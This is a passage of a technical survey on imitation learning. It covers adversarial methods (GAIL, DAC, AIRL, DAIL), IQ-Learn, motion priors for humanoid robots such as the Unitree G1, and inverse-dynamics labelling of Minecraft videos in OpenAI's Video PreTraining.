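GAIL trains its policy on the latest trajectories and then discards them. DAC stores all its trajectories and keeps learning from them, which is called *off-policy* training. On average, DAC needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL. Because DAC reuses old trajectories, its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. A correction for this exists but is hard to estimate, and DAC worked well without it.

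The large study also found that off-policy methods needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO, a close relative of the TRPO method used in GAIL. Other popular additions made little difference. Adding expert data to the policy's replay buffer, for instance, improved results only slightly and made them worse on Humanoid.

Rescaling each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 had one of the largest effects, and often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning method. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and papers may not mention it. So when two papers disagree about which method is better, the cause may be a setting unrelated to either method.

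### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Nearly all tests of adversarial imitation use demonstrations from a trained program, because they are cheap and their quality is easy to control. On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could check whether the conclusions also hold for human demonstrations. Several did not:

| Choice | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
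| Best reward formula | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
| What the discriminator should receive | States and actions | States only |
| Handicapping the discriminator | Less important | More important |

People pause to think, and they may act differently in the same state depending on what came before. The demonstrators also stopped when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, so it could not match their behavior exactly.

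This may explain why the best formula changed. With an ideal discriminator, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ corresponds to a distance that becomes infinite if the learner does anything the expert never does. GAIL's formula corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite and so tolerates some unavoidable differences. The explanation is plausible but rests on two tasks, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. Still, the two tasks show that a ranking based on program-generated demonstrations may not hold for human ones.

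Discriminators that received only states did almost as well as those that also received actions, even with the program's demonstrations. This is also relevant to imitation without recorded actions.

### A reward that survives a change of scene

The formula $\log D - \log(1-D)$ comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes, whereas GAIL does not produce a usable reward.

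Suppose an expert crosses a room whose only exit is on the left. A reward for moving left would explain the demonstrations and even speed up learning. But if someone moves the exit to the right, this reward sends the robot into a wall, whereas a reward for being outside still works. AIRL tries to separate the two kinds of reward by giving the discriminator a particular form:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

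Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning adapts Finn and colleagues' discriminator to single steps instead of whole trajectories. The function $g$ is the reward to keep, while $h$ can absorb hints such as "further left is better". The $h$ terms cancel over a long attempt, so they don't affect which policy is best. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state.

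This form is of little use to someone who only wants a policy. In the large study, adding $h$ hardly affected performance, and including $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the discriminator significantly reduced it, mainly because including this term did not work well with off-policy training.

### Removing the discriminator

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proposed a way to avoid the contest between two networks. It trains a single network, $Q(s,a)$, for the long-term value of each action, and derives both the policy and the reward from it:

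$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

If two actions have $Q$ values of 2 and 1, the policy picks the first one 73% of the time. If that action leads to a state with $V = 1.5$ and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its reward is $2 - 1.35 = 0.65$. Training changes $Q$ to give the expert's steps higher rewards than the learner's. The policy is computed from $Q$, so no second network has to be trained to match it. The method adds fewer than 15 lines to standard reinforcement learning code.

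*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) adopts IQ-Learn, which has no adversary, because adversarial training is unstable. But IQ-Learn isn't always stable either. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), which introduced the SPOIL method, points out that IQ-Learn relies heavily on added penalties because its objective can change abruptly and be hard to optimize.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared adversarial methods with several alternatives, though not IQ-Learn, and gave each method the same budget for tuning. Their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods. These are some of their average scores on four simulated bodies:

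| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true score | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Behavior cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

In GMMIL, the best of the newer methods, the learner still practices in the simulator, but a similarity measure fixed in advance replaces the trained discriminator. The reward for a state-action pair is its average similarity to the expert's pairs, optionally minus its average similarity to the learner's own. Comparing every pair with every other takes over 10 gigabytes of memory at common settings, ten times as much as the other methods use.

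The comparison put GAIL at a disadvantage. Arulkumaran and Lillrank replaced its reward with $\log D - \log(1-D)$ and left out the absorbing state, a combination that Kostrikov and colleagues had found encourages agents to end episodes early. GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper is what we would expect if the simulated body fell over at once. The reinforcement learner was also weak, earning less than half the demonstrations' score on Walker even when trained on the true reward. Cloning needs no reinforcement learner, and it had plenty of data. Each dataset contained a million steps, or up to 50,000 state-action pairs after thinning.

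Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion. They kept the discriminator and searched for a better formula to turn its output into a reward. Let $x = \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where it goes less often. A trained discriminator estimates $x$. GAIL's reward is $\log(1+e^x)$ and AIRL's is $x$.

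A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The program trained policies with each new formula on a simplified version of Space Invaders, measured how far their behavior was from the expert's, and kept the best formulas for the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

$$r(x) = 0.5\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big).$$

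Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL. Its reward always lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for very poor behavior. During training, most of the learner's pairs had $x$ between −1 and 0, and values near −2 were typical of random play. GAIL's reward is 0.69 at $x = 0$ and 0.13 at $x = -2$, about a fifth as much. DAIL's reward falls from 0.25 to 0.002 between the same two points, so it is more than 100 times larger for matching the expert than for playing at random.

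They then compared DAIL with cloning and IQ-Learn, using ten thinned demonstrations per task. On this scale, random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DAIL | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn scored clearly below cloning on three tasks and about the same on Walker. Chirra and colleagues used its official code and cite two other papers with similar results. Still, the *IQ-Learn* paper reports state-of-the-art performance, so scores no better than random suggest that the method failed to train in this setup, perhaps for lack of tuning. DAIL probably reached 1.72 on Hopper because the expert was mediocre, since several other adversarial methods also scored around 1.5 there.

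Other formulas did better than DAIL in some tests. On three small video games, DAIL beat GAIL with three of five ways of handling the discriminator and did worse with the other two. On an arm-reaching task, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.94 for a formula based on another standard distance. DAIL's reward is never negative, so it also has a bias toward staying alive in games that can end early. This bias could not affect the tests on simulated bodies, because every attempt lasted 1,000 steps.

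The results of the two comparisons conflict less than their recommendations do. Cloning did well with up to 50,000 pairs and badly with about 500. Thinning the demonstrations, a custom that goes back to GAIL, puts cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full recordings. Arulkumaran and Lillrank see little practical reason for thinning, since nobody with a complete recording would throw away 95% of it. GMMIL's results are harder to dismiss, because it beat the adversarial methods with the same data and the same weak reinforcement learner.

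### When practice replaces demonstrations

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, asked why adversarial methods can manage with a single demonstration. On Hopper, they measured how many points each learner lost compared with the expert:

| Steps per attempt | Behavior cloning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
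| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Their explanation depends on what happens after a mistake. In a simple example, a task has two steps and two good states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. The right action leads to A or B with equal probability, while the wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out. The learner has two demonstrations, and both happen to start in A.

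No demonstration starts in B, so a cloned policy picks its first action there at random. It starts in B half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases, so it ends up in the bad state in a quarter of attempts. The adversarial learner has the same demonstrations, but it also learns from practice that the wrong action leads to the bad state, where the expert never goes. To match the expert's states at the second step, it has to choose the right action at the first.

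Xu and colleagues proved that in tasks of this kind an ideal adversarial learner makes no mistakes before the last step. If each step's reward is at most 1, the learner therefore loses about 1 or less, however long the task is, while cloning can lose the whole reward. The proof assumes a limited number of states and a learner that knows the effects of its actions. A hopping robot's task is a fairly good example of this kind, because a serious mistake makes the robot fall.

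The advantage disappears if actions have no effect on later states. Suppose that A and B are again equally likely, but the task has only one step, and four of ten demonstrations happen to start in A and six in B. The expert takes the right action in A in 40% of the recordings, but the learner will start there 50% of the time. A learner that takes the right action in A only 80% of the time exactly matches the 40% that arose by chance. Its total mismatch with the recordings is 0.2, the same as for a learner that is always right, so the adversarial objective scores both equally. Cloning copies the right action in both states.

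Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) describe the tradeoff more generally in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs depends on how many policies the expert might be following, while the number their adversarial method needs depends on how many rewards might explain the expert's behavior. If the possible rewards are few and simple, the learner can learn the rest through practice. If there is only one possible reward, it needs no demonstrations.

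Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple, fixed rule in an unpredictable environment, because it only has to match the expert's actions. An adversarial learner also has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state. Those frequencies vary by chance from one recording to the next, so the guaranteed limit on the learner's error shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added.

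### Practicing in a learned model

Li and colleagues' method also learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. All of the learner's experience improves the model, even after the reward has changed. The discriminator is then used to find a reward from the demonstrations, and the model to work out which actions earn it. In the theoretical version, the learner considers all models that fit its experience well and plans with the most favorable one. If that model is too optimistic, the next attempt reveals the error.

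They compared a practical version of the new method with cloning, GAIL and OPT-AIL (an adversarial method without a learned model), using 64 demonstrations per task. On Hopper and Walker, the new method and OPT-AIL scored about the same, at least 90% of the expert's score. On Humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, the new method 5,816, OPT-AIL 2,014, GAIL 1,614 and cloning 343. The new method needed about 90,000 steps of practice on Humanoid, compared with 220,000 for OPT-AIL.

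Ho and Ermon's GAIL policies matched the expert on Humanoid, but only after extensive practice. At 20 actions a second, that practice would take 43 days, while 90,000 steps would take 75 minutes. The results come from three training runs per task in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

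## Humanoid robots taught by recorded human motion

The simulated bodies in those tests mostly learned from programs that controlled identical bodies. Humanoid robots can also learn from people, using large collections of recordings made by *motion capture*, in which cameras follow a person's body and software works out the position of each joint many times a second. These recordings contain no actions, since they show a knee straightening but not how hard the muscles pulled. A robot with motors instead of muscles couldn't use that information anyway.

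### Judging the change instead of the action

Adversarial imitation needs only a small change to work without actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, gave the discriminator the next state $s'$ in place of the action. Their method, GAIfO, otherwise works like Ho and Ermon's. The discriminator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D(s,s'))],$$

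and the policy learns by practice to make this number small. The theory carries over too, with an occupancy measure that counts transitions from one state to the next:

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The sum over $a$ adds up all the ways of getting from $s$ to $s'$, so the formula no longer distinguishes between them.

If a state is just a pose, a learner needs pairs of consecutive states to distinguish walking forward from walking backward. A film of someone walking contains the same poses when played backward, so a learner that matched only single states could walk backward and still match the film perfectly.

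Pairs of consecutive states don't always show which action the expert took. A robot stays still whether it leans on a wall with a force of 10 newtons or 50, so the pairs are identical. (ALOHA's designers recorded the leader arms for a similar reason.) Torabi and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they want the learner to have the same effect on its surroundings as the expert, even if its actions differ. Matching the pairs means matching the actions if the learner has the same body as the expert and each action in a given state leads to a different next state.

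A learner with a different body may be unable to match the expert's state pairs. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of a slow robot imitating a fast one. If the expert moves ten centimeters per step and the learner can move only five, the learner can pass through all the same places but can't reproduce any of the expert's transitions. Methods for this situation compare single states instead, which makes the direction of motion ambiguous again unless the state includes velocity.

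Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated tasks that included balancing a double pendulum, hopping and walking, and averaged the results over ten trials. GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. In most tests it did far better than two other methods that also lacked the actions. One guessed the missing actions and then cloned them. It did very well on the double pendulum but badly on hopping and walking, probably because of compounding error. The other rewarded the learner for being at the same stage of the task as the demonstration at each moment, which works poorly for repetitive movements.

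GAIfO also learned from images, with three consecutive frames as the discriminator's input. It fell short of the expert but matched a reinforcement learner that had the same kind of images and the true reward. The shortfall is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of learning from images than to the lack of actions in the demonstrations.

### Adversarial motion priors

A robot that walks like a person also has to go where its operator wants. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combined the two aims for simulated characters in computer animation. Its method, *adversarial motion priors*, uses a discriminator trained on motion clips to reward natural movement, and an ordinary reward function for the task. The clips don't need labels and don't have to show the task. The largest collection in the paper had 56 clips, a little over seven minutes of movement.

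The discriminator receives pairs of successive states, as in GAIfO, but its training aims for an output of +1 on pairs from the clips and −1 on pairs from the learner:

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\left[(D(s,s')-1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D(s,s')+1)^2\right] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\left[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\right].$$

Without the last term, the best output for a pair would be $(p-q)/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the pair's frequency in the clips and $q$ is its frequency in the learner's practice. A pair three times as common in the clips as in practice gets 0.5, and one equally common in both gets 0.

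The last term is the *gradient penalty*, which keeps the discriminator from memorizing the few minutes of clips by penalizing steep changes in its output around the recorded movements. Peng and colleagues set $w$ to 10, so a slope of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.05 and a slope of 1 gives a penalty of 5. In their tests, the gradient penalty was the most important component of the method, which fits the later finding that adversarial imitation generally needs a restricted discriminator.

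The learner's reward for natural movement, the *style reward*, is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\right).$$

For the three main values of $D$ this gives:

$$D=1:\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = 1, \qquad D=0:\; 1-\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = 0.75, \qquad D=-1:\; 1-\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 0.$$

If a learner matched the clips perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than output 0, so the learner would earn 0.75 per step. The reward is never negative, so it favors long attempts, the same bias that helped GAIL on Hopper. This bias does little harm for a robot that is supposed to stay on its feet.

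The total reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and the style reward. Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5. Suppose one gait scores 1.0 for the task and 0.2 for style, and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 0.60 and 0.75, so training favors the second, more natural gait. With weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, the totals are 0.92 and 0.79, so training favors the first gait, which does the task better.

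### From a human body to a robot's

Before a robot can use recorded human motion, software has to convert the motion to fit the robot's limbs and joints, which is called *retargeting*. A person with 90-centimeter legs who opens them to an angle of 40 degrees takes a step of $2 \times 0.9 \times \sin 20° \approx 0.62$ meters. A robot with 60-centimeter legs at the same angle covers 0.41 meters. If the software copies both the leg angles and the distance traveled, the robot's standing foot has to slide about 20 centimeters at every step. Shortening the distance prevents the sliding, but then the robot's hand may not reach a door handle that the person reached in the recording.

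Sliding is one of several common faults. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) measures it as the share of frames in which a foot on the ground moves horizontally faster than a set limit. *ReActor* (2026) also measures how often the feet sink more than a centimeter into the floor, how far they hover above it when they should be touching, and how often parts of the robot pass through each other. *OmniRetarget* (2025) found significant sliding and penetration in all three widely used programs it tested, and *ReActor* later found faulty ground contact in *OmniRetarget*'s own method. Each paper introduces a competing program, so its rankings may be biased, but the papers agree on which faults occur.

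These faults affect what the robot learns. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) trained robots to follow retargeted motions and identified sinking feet, intersecting limbs and sudden jumps in speed as the critical errors. If the clips used to train a motion prior contain physically impossible movements, a discriminator can recognize the clips by those movements alone, and the learner cannot match them however long it trains. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated character may be unable to reproduce some human transitions.

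One remedy is to replace the flawed clips with recordings of a simulated robot. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *T-GMP*, recorded people on several kinds of terrain and found floating feet and excessive tilting in the retargeted motions. They used these motions as a prior to train a separate policy for each terrain, giving the policies information that a real robot would not have. They then recorded the motions these policies produced, which are physically possible at least in the simulator, and used them as the reference for the final policy.

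### Walking with less energy

Even a perfect conversion of human motion to a robot copies only the shape of the movement. Human tendons store and return energy that a typical humanoid's motors have to supply. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* that similar movement therefore does not imply similar work by the motors, and they measured that work.

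They retargeted 127 clips of people walking to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints and a mass of 33 kilograms. They then trained it in simulation to walk at a commanded speed in any direction, with weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style. Training took 369 million steps across 1,024 simulated robots, or a combined 85 days of walking at 50 control steps per second.

They compared training with and without the motion prior, and with and without a second aid. For the second aid, the simulator tilted gravity by up to five degrees early in training, as if the robot were walking downhill, and extra rewards encouraged steady, economical progress. All of this help disappeared well before training ended. The table gives averages over three training runs for forward walking. Energy cost is the work done by the motors divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered, compared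 at equal speeds:

| Training | Energy cost | Error in speed | Attempts that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 0.564 | 0.11 m/s | 0.02% |
| Tilted gravity | 0.543 | 0.12 m/s | 0.07% |
| Motion prior | 0.498 | 0.26 m/s | 16% |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.24 m/s | 4.6% |

The motion prior alone reduced energy use by 11.7%, and the two aids together reduced it by 18.7%. But the prior more than doubled the error in speed, and the robot failed to make progress in about one attempt in six. Choi and colleagues attribute this to slower acceleration. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between training runs, so the one-in-six figure is uncertain.

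The prior also changed how the energy for forward walking was divided among the hips, knees and ankles. The knees' share fell from 31% to 17%, close to the human range of 14–17%. The ankles' share doubled to 11%, but human ankles supply 40–50%. The robot's posture became more upright and human-looking, but its hips still supplied most of the energy.

On the real robot, the prior reduced the cost of forward walking from 0.581 to 0.521, and both aids together reduced it to 0.436. Each figure comes from one policy and two to six short walks.

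### Natural posture and balance

A robot whose motion looks natural can still recover badly from a push. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADP* that the states in a motion prior are the wrong ones for recovery. Joint angles and speeds describe the robot's posture, but recovery depends on momentum and on when and how hard the feet press on the ground. After a simulated sideways push, these quantities left their normal range within 20 milliseconds, while the joint measurements took 160 milliseconds to show a comparable change.

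Lee and colleagues' method, *adversarial dynamics priors*, keeps the least-squares discriminator and the style reward formula but changes the discriminator's input. The new input covers eight consecutive time steps and includes the motion of the robot's center of mass, its angular momentum, the forces on its feet and which feet are touching the ground. Motion capture does not supply this data, so they calculated the reference movements with an optimizer, using a simplified robot that consists of one rigid body and two points of contact.

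They tested simulated G1 robots by suddenly changing their speed in one of four directions. For the second column of results, they raised the push in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds and noted the largest one that at least 80% of the robots survived. The other columns are for a push of 99 newton-seconds, which changes the robot's speed by three meters per second:

| Training | Stayed up | Largest push tolerated | Recovery time |
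|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 49.5 N·s | 10.5 s |
| Motion prior | 73.4% | 99.0 N·s | 4.8 s |
| Dynamics prior | 91.4% | 115.5 N·s | 2.5 s |

The tolerated push rose by 16.7%, which is a single step of the test. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because robots using the motion prior supposedly met the 80% standard at 99 newton-seconds, but only 73.4% of them stayed up at that push in the other test. The difference in survival is therefore better evidence than the 16.7%. Part of the gain in recovery time also comes from fewer falls, because each fall counted as a long recovery of fixed length.

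The ordinary motion prior greatly improved balance compared with the task reward alone, but the robots were still unsteady while recovering. After one sideways push, they returned to the right speed, but their bodies kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds.

The new method depends heavily on its settings. With four steps of input instead of eight, only 49% of the robots stayed up, and with sixteen only 34%, both worse than the ordinary motion prior. Lee and colleagues trained the motion prior on movements from their optimizer instead of human recordings. That makes the comparison of inputs fair but does not show how a prior trained on good motion capture would have done. Their tests on a real robot were demonstrations without measurements.

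### When several styles become one

The learner may settle on only a few of the many ways of moving shown in the clips, a problem known as *mode collapse* that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, the discriminator counteracts it. Suppose the clips show dodges to the left, right, front and back equally often, but the learner only dodges backward. The best discriminator scores this dodge $(0.25-1)/(0.25+1) = -0.6$, for a style reward of 0.36, while a perfect dodge to the left would earn 1. But the learner must discover that dodge through practice, and its first clumsy attempts resemble none of the clips.

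Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, dealt with this by sorting 90 clips of people dodging into four groups by direction and training a discriminator on each group. At every step, the program works out which way the robot should escape and takes the style reward from the discriminator for that direction. With a single discriminator for all the clips, the robot hardly ever dodged forward, and it was hit and fell more often.

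In simulation, the G1's success depended on how long the ball took to arrive. The robot dodged and stayed upright 12% of the time when it had less than 0.4 seconds, 65% when it had 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and about 95% when it had more. A competing method, which Zhang and colleagues retrained on the same clips, reached 6%, 37% and about 80%, though it used less power and recovered sooner. A real robot of a different model, the EngineAI PM01, dodged 22 of 30 thrown balls using the new policy. Six balls hit the robot, and it fell twice. A motion-capture system supplied the ball's position, so the trial did not test the robot's ability to see the ball.

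Other teams divide the clips by what the robot is doing or where it is. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses just three clips, one each of walking, running and getting up after a fall. One of its two discriminators covers getting up and takes over when the body tilts past a fixed angle (37 degrees in the paper's text but 66 in its formula). The other covers walking and running and receives the commanded speed. With a single policy, a real G1 got up from its front and its back and then walked and ran, but the paper gives no success rates.

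Guo and colleagues' discriminator receives a height map of the ground, so it can reward outstretched arms on a narrow beam and a lower stance on stairs. Their simulated robot crossed the beam 97% of the time and descended the stairs 94% of the time, compared with 87% and 83% with a standard motion prior. Removing the height map from the discriminator cut their robot's rates to 81% and 82%, but made almost no difference to climbing the stairs, which succeeded 96% of the time either way.

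All these divisions rely on someone knowing which clips belong to which situation. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to have the program learn this during practice. It records which movements worked better than expected in a given situation, such as turning when the target is behind the robot, and gives similar clips more weight in that situation. This raised the task reward on all five simulated tasks tested, including dodging a ball and dribbling one. It also made the learner less dependent on a balanced collection of clips, since an ordinary prior tends to favor whatever movement is most common in the collection.

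### Following a recording directly

*Motion tracking*, an older approach, uses no discriminator. It rewards the robot at each moment for matching the pose, speed and position in a particular clip. This avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, and a robot that has to follow a clip of a forward dodge can't substitute a backward one. In Peng and colleagues' own comparison, tracking usually reproduced the recorded poses more accurately than the motion prior did. Zhang and colleagues credit tracking trained on large collections of human motion with much of the recent progress in humanoid control, including robots that play tennis and ride skateboards.

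Tracking a recorded clip causes problems when events depart from the recording. If a push delays a robot by half a step, a tracking reward penalizes it for being behind the clip even while it is recovering sensibly. Lee and colleagues note this problem in methods that depend on a target pose. By contrast, a motion prior rewards any transition that resembles the clips, in any order. Tracking also needs something to choose the clip. This is easy for a dance, but a robot dodging a ball would need a second system to pick the right movement within a few tenths of a second.

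## Minecraft learned from online video

Motion priors and tracking don't need the expert's actions. Another option is to infer those actions and then use ordinary behavior cloning. Video games suit this approach because an action is just a combination of key presses and mouse movements, and people have posted a huge amount of recorded play online. Most of these recordings show only the screen, not the player's inputs.

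### Working backward from the result

An *inverse dynamics model* infers an action from what happened before and after it. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) defines the basic version as a mapping from two consecutive states to the action between them. With video, the model can use a longer stretch of frames. If $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $T$ is the last frame, a policy and an inverse dynamics model estimate

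$$\text{policy:}\;\; \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad \text{inverse model:}\;\; p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\dots,o_T).$$

The inverse model's input differs from the policy's only in including frames after $t$, but these make the problem much easier. Suppose players who reach a certain fork in a cave go left half the time. A policy can't predict the turn with more than 50% accuracy. The inverse model also has the next few frames, in which the view swings to the left, so it can infer that the player moved the mouse left. It only has to learn how the game responds to its controls, without learning what people want to do, as the policy must.

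The inverse model's errors don't compound either, because a wrong label doesn't change the next frame of a finished video. Some actions leave no trace on screen, such as holding the forward key while facing a wall, but in a game these are usually not worth copying.

### Learning from random play

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, combined an inverse dynamics model with cloning. This is the method that did well on the double pendulum but badly on hopping and walking in their later comparison with GAIfO. It has four steps:

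1. The learner takes random actions and records each one with the states before and after it.
2. A network learns from these records to infer the action from the two states.
3. The network labels every pair of consecutive states in the expert's demonstrations with the most probable action.
4. The learner clones the labelled demonstrations.

The learner does all its practice before it receives the demonstrations, and can reuse what it learned for other tasks. In Reacher, for example, the inverse model covers only the arm, so it still works when the target moves.

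The random practice took 5,000 steps on Reacher and 500,000 on Ant. GAIL and feature expectation matching needed at least 40 times as many steps to perform as well, even though they had the expert's actions. With enough practice, GAIL did slightly better on Ant. On Mountain Car, the new method did worse than the others, possibly because a car driven at random seldom gets far up the slopes.

Random play is a poor source of examples when a task requires skill. Torabi and colleagues therefore added an optional loop in which the learner tries its cloned policy, retrains the inverse model on the results and labels the demonstrations again. But *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) points out that the original loop retrains only on the newest attempts. If the policy is still weak, those attempts can make the inverse model worse, so the paper's method also keeps some of the earlier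 random play.

Even with mixed data, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues explain in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the inverse model improves on a sequence it labels badly only if the policy performs something similar, and the policy may need correct labels to learn to do that. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them, a player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. A policy that presses the button with probability one half at each step has one chance in $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, of doing this.

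### Video PreTraining

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, avoided the problem by paying people to play. Human players reach most of the relevant situations in the game, so the inverse model needs no practice of its own. The method, VPT for short, works like this:

1. **Record some labelled play.** Contractors played Minecraft normally for $20 an hour while a program saved the screen, keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. The inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this.
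2. **Train the inverse model.** It receives 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and labels all of them at once. On recordings held out from training, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements.
3. **Collect videos.** Searches for phrases like "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours. A classifier then removed other game modes and segments with logos or a picture of the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The classifier learned from 8,800 images, which cost $320 to label.
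4. **Label the videos.** The inverse model works through each video in overlapping windows and keeps only the labels for the middle 64 frames of each. Except at the ends of a video, every label therefore draws on at least 1.6 seconds of later play.
5. **Clone the behavior.** A policy with half a billion parameters trains on the inferred actions, using only current and past frames. This took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

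Pauses caused trouble here too. People press nothing in 35% of frames, but early cloned policies often did nothing over 95% of the time, so Baker and colleagues removed the frames without any input.

They also tested how much labelled play the method needs. They trained inverse models on different amounts, used each to label the same 3,000 hours of video, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing when the inverse model had trained on less than 10 hours of play, and made crafting tables only when it had trained on 50 hours or more. Training it on more than 100 hours brought little or no improvement. A hundred hours cost about $2,000, compared with about $40,000 for the labelled play used in the full project. They estimated that the smaller amount would have been enough for most of their results, but this is an extrapolation, because they had not repeated the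 whole project with it.

Paying contractors for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same rate. Using the contractors' play to train an inverse model also worked better than cloning it directly. In one comparison, policies cloned from up to 1,000 hours of contractor play never made a crafting table, and only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours of video made one.

### What the videos taught

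The cloned policy learned to chop down trees, turn logs into planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Most later tools require a crafting table, which an experienced player can make in about 50 seconds, or 970 actions.

The figure is low partly because many videos start long after the player has built the basic tools, and because the policy could not be told what to make. Baker and colleagues therefore continued training on two narrower collections.

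One dataset was the 3,000 hours of video from the labelling test, taken from the first five minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a new game. Training on it led the policy to make 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but produced no new skills. The other dataset was about 420 hours of recordings of contractors building simple houses, which cost about $8,000 and included the true actions. After training on these, the policy made wooden tools and then stone ones, which take an experienced player 2.3 minutes.

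The policy also made 213 times as many crafting tables as the baseline. If the baseline made 0.19 per hour, that is about 40 an hour, or seven times the contractors' rate. Players don't need that many, so the count measures how readily the policy uses a skill rather than how well it plays.

Policies learned more from the house-building data when they had first trained on more video, and only the policy trained on the full 70,000 hours of video made stone tools. That policy also had a larger network than the others in the comparison, so the amount of video may not fully explain its success.

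### Toward a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. A player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron ore, a furnace to smelt the ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The reward function gave points for each item along the way, such as 1/8 for a log, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Everything up to the iron pickaxe was worth 24 points.

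The results depended on where training started:

| Starting policy | Average reward | Most advanced item learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Cloned from all the videos | About 13 | Furnace and iron ore |
| Then cloned from early-game videos | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
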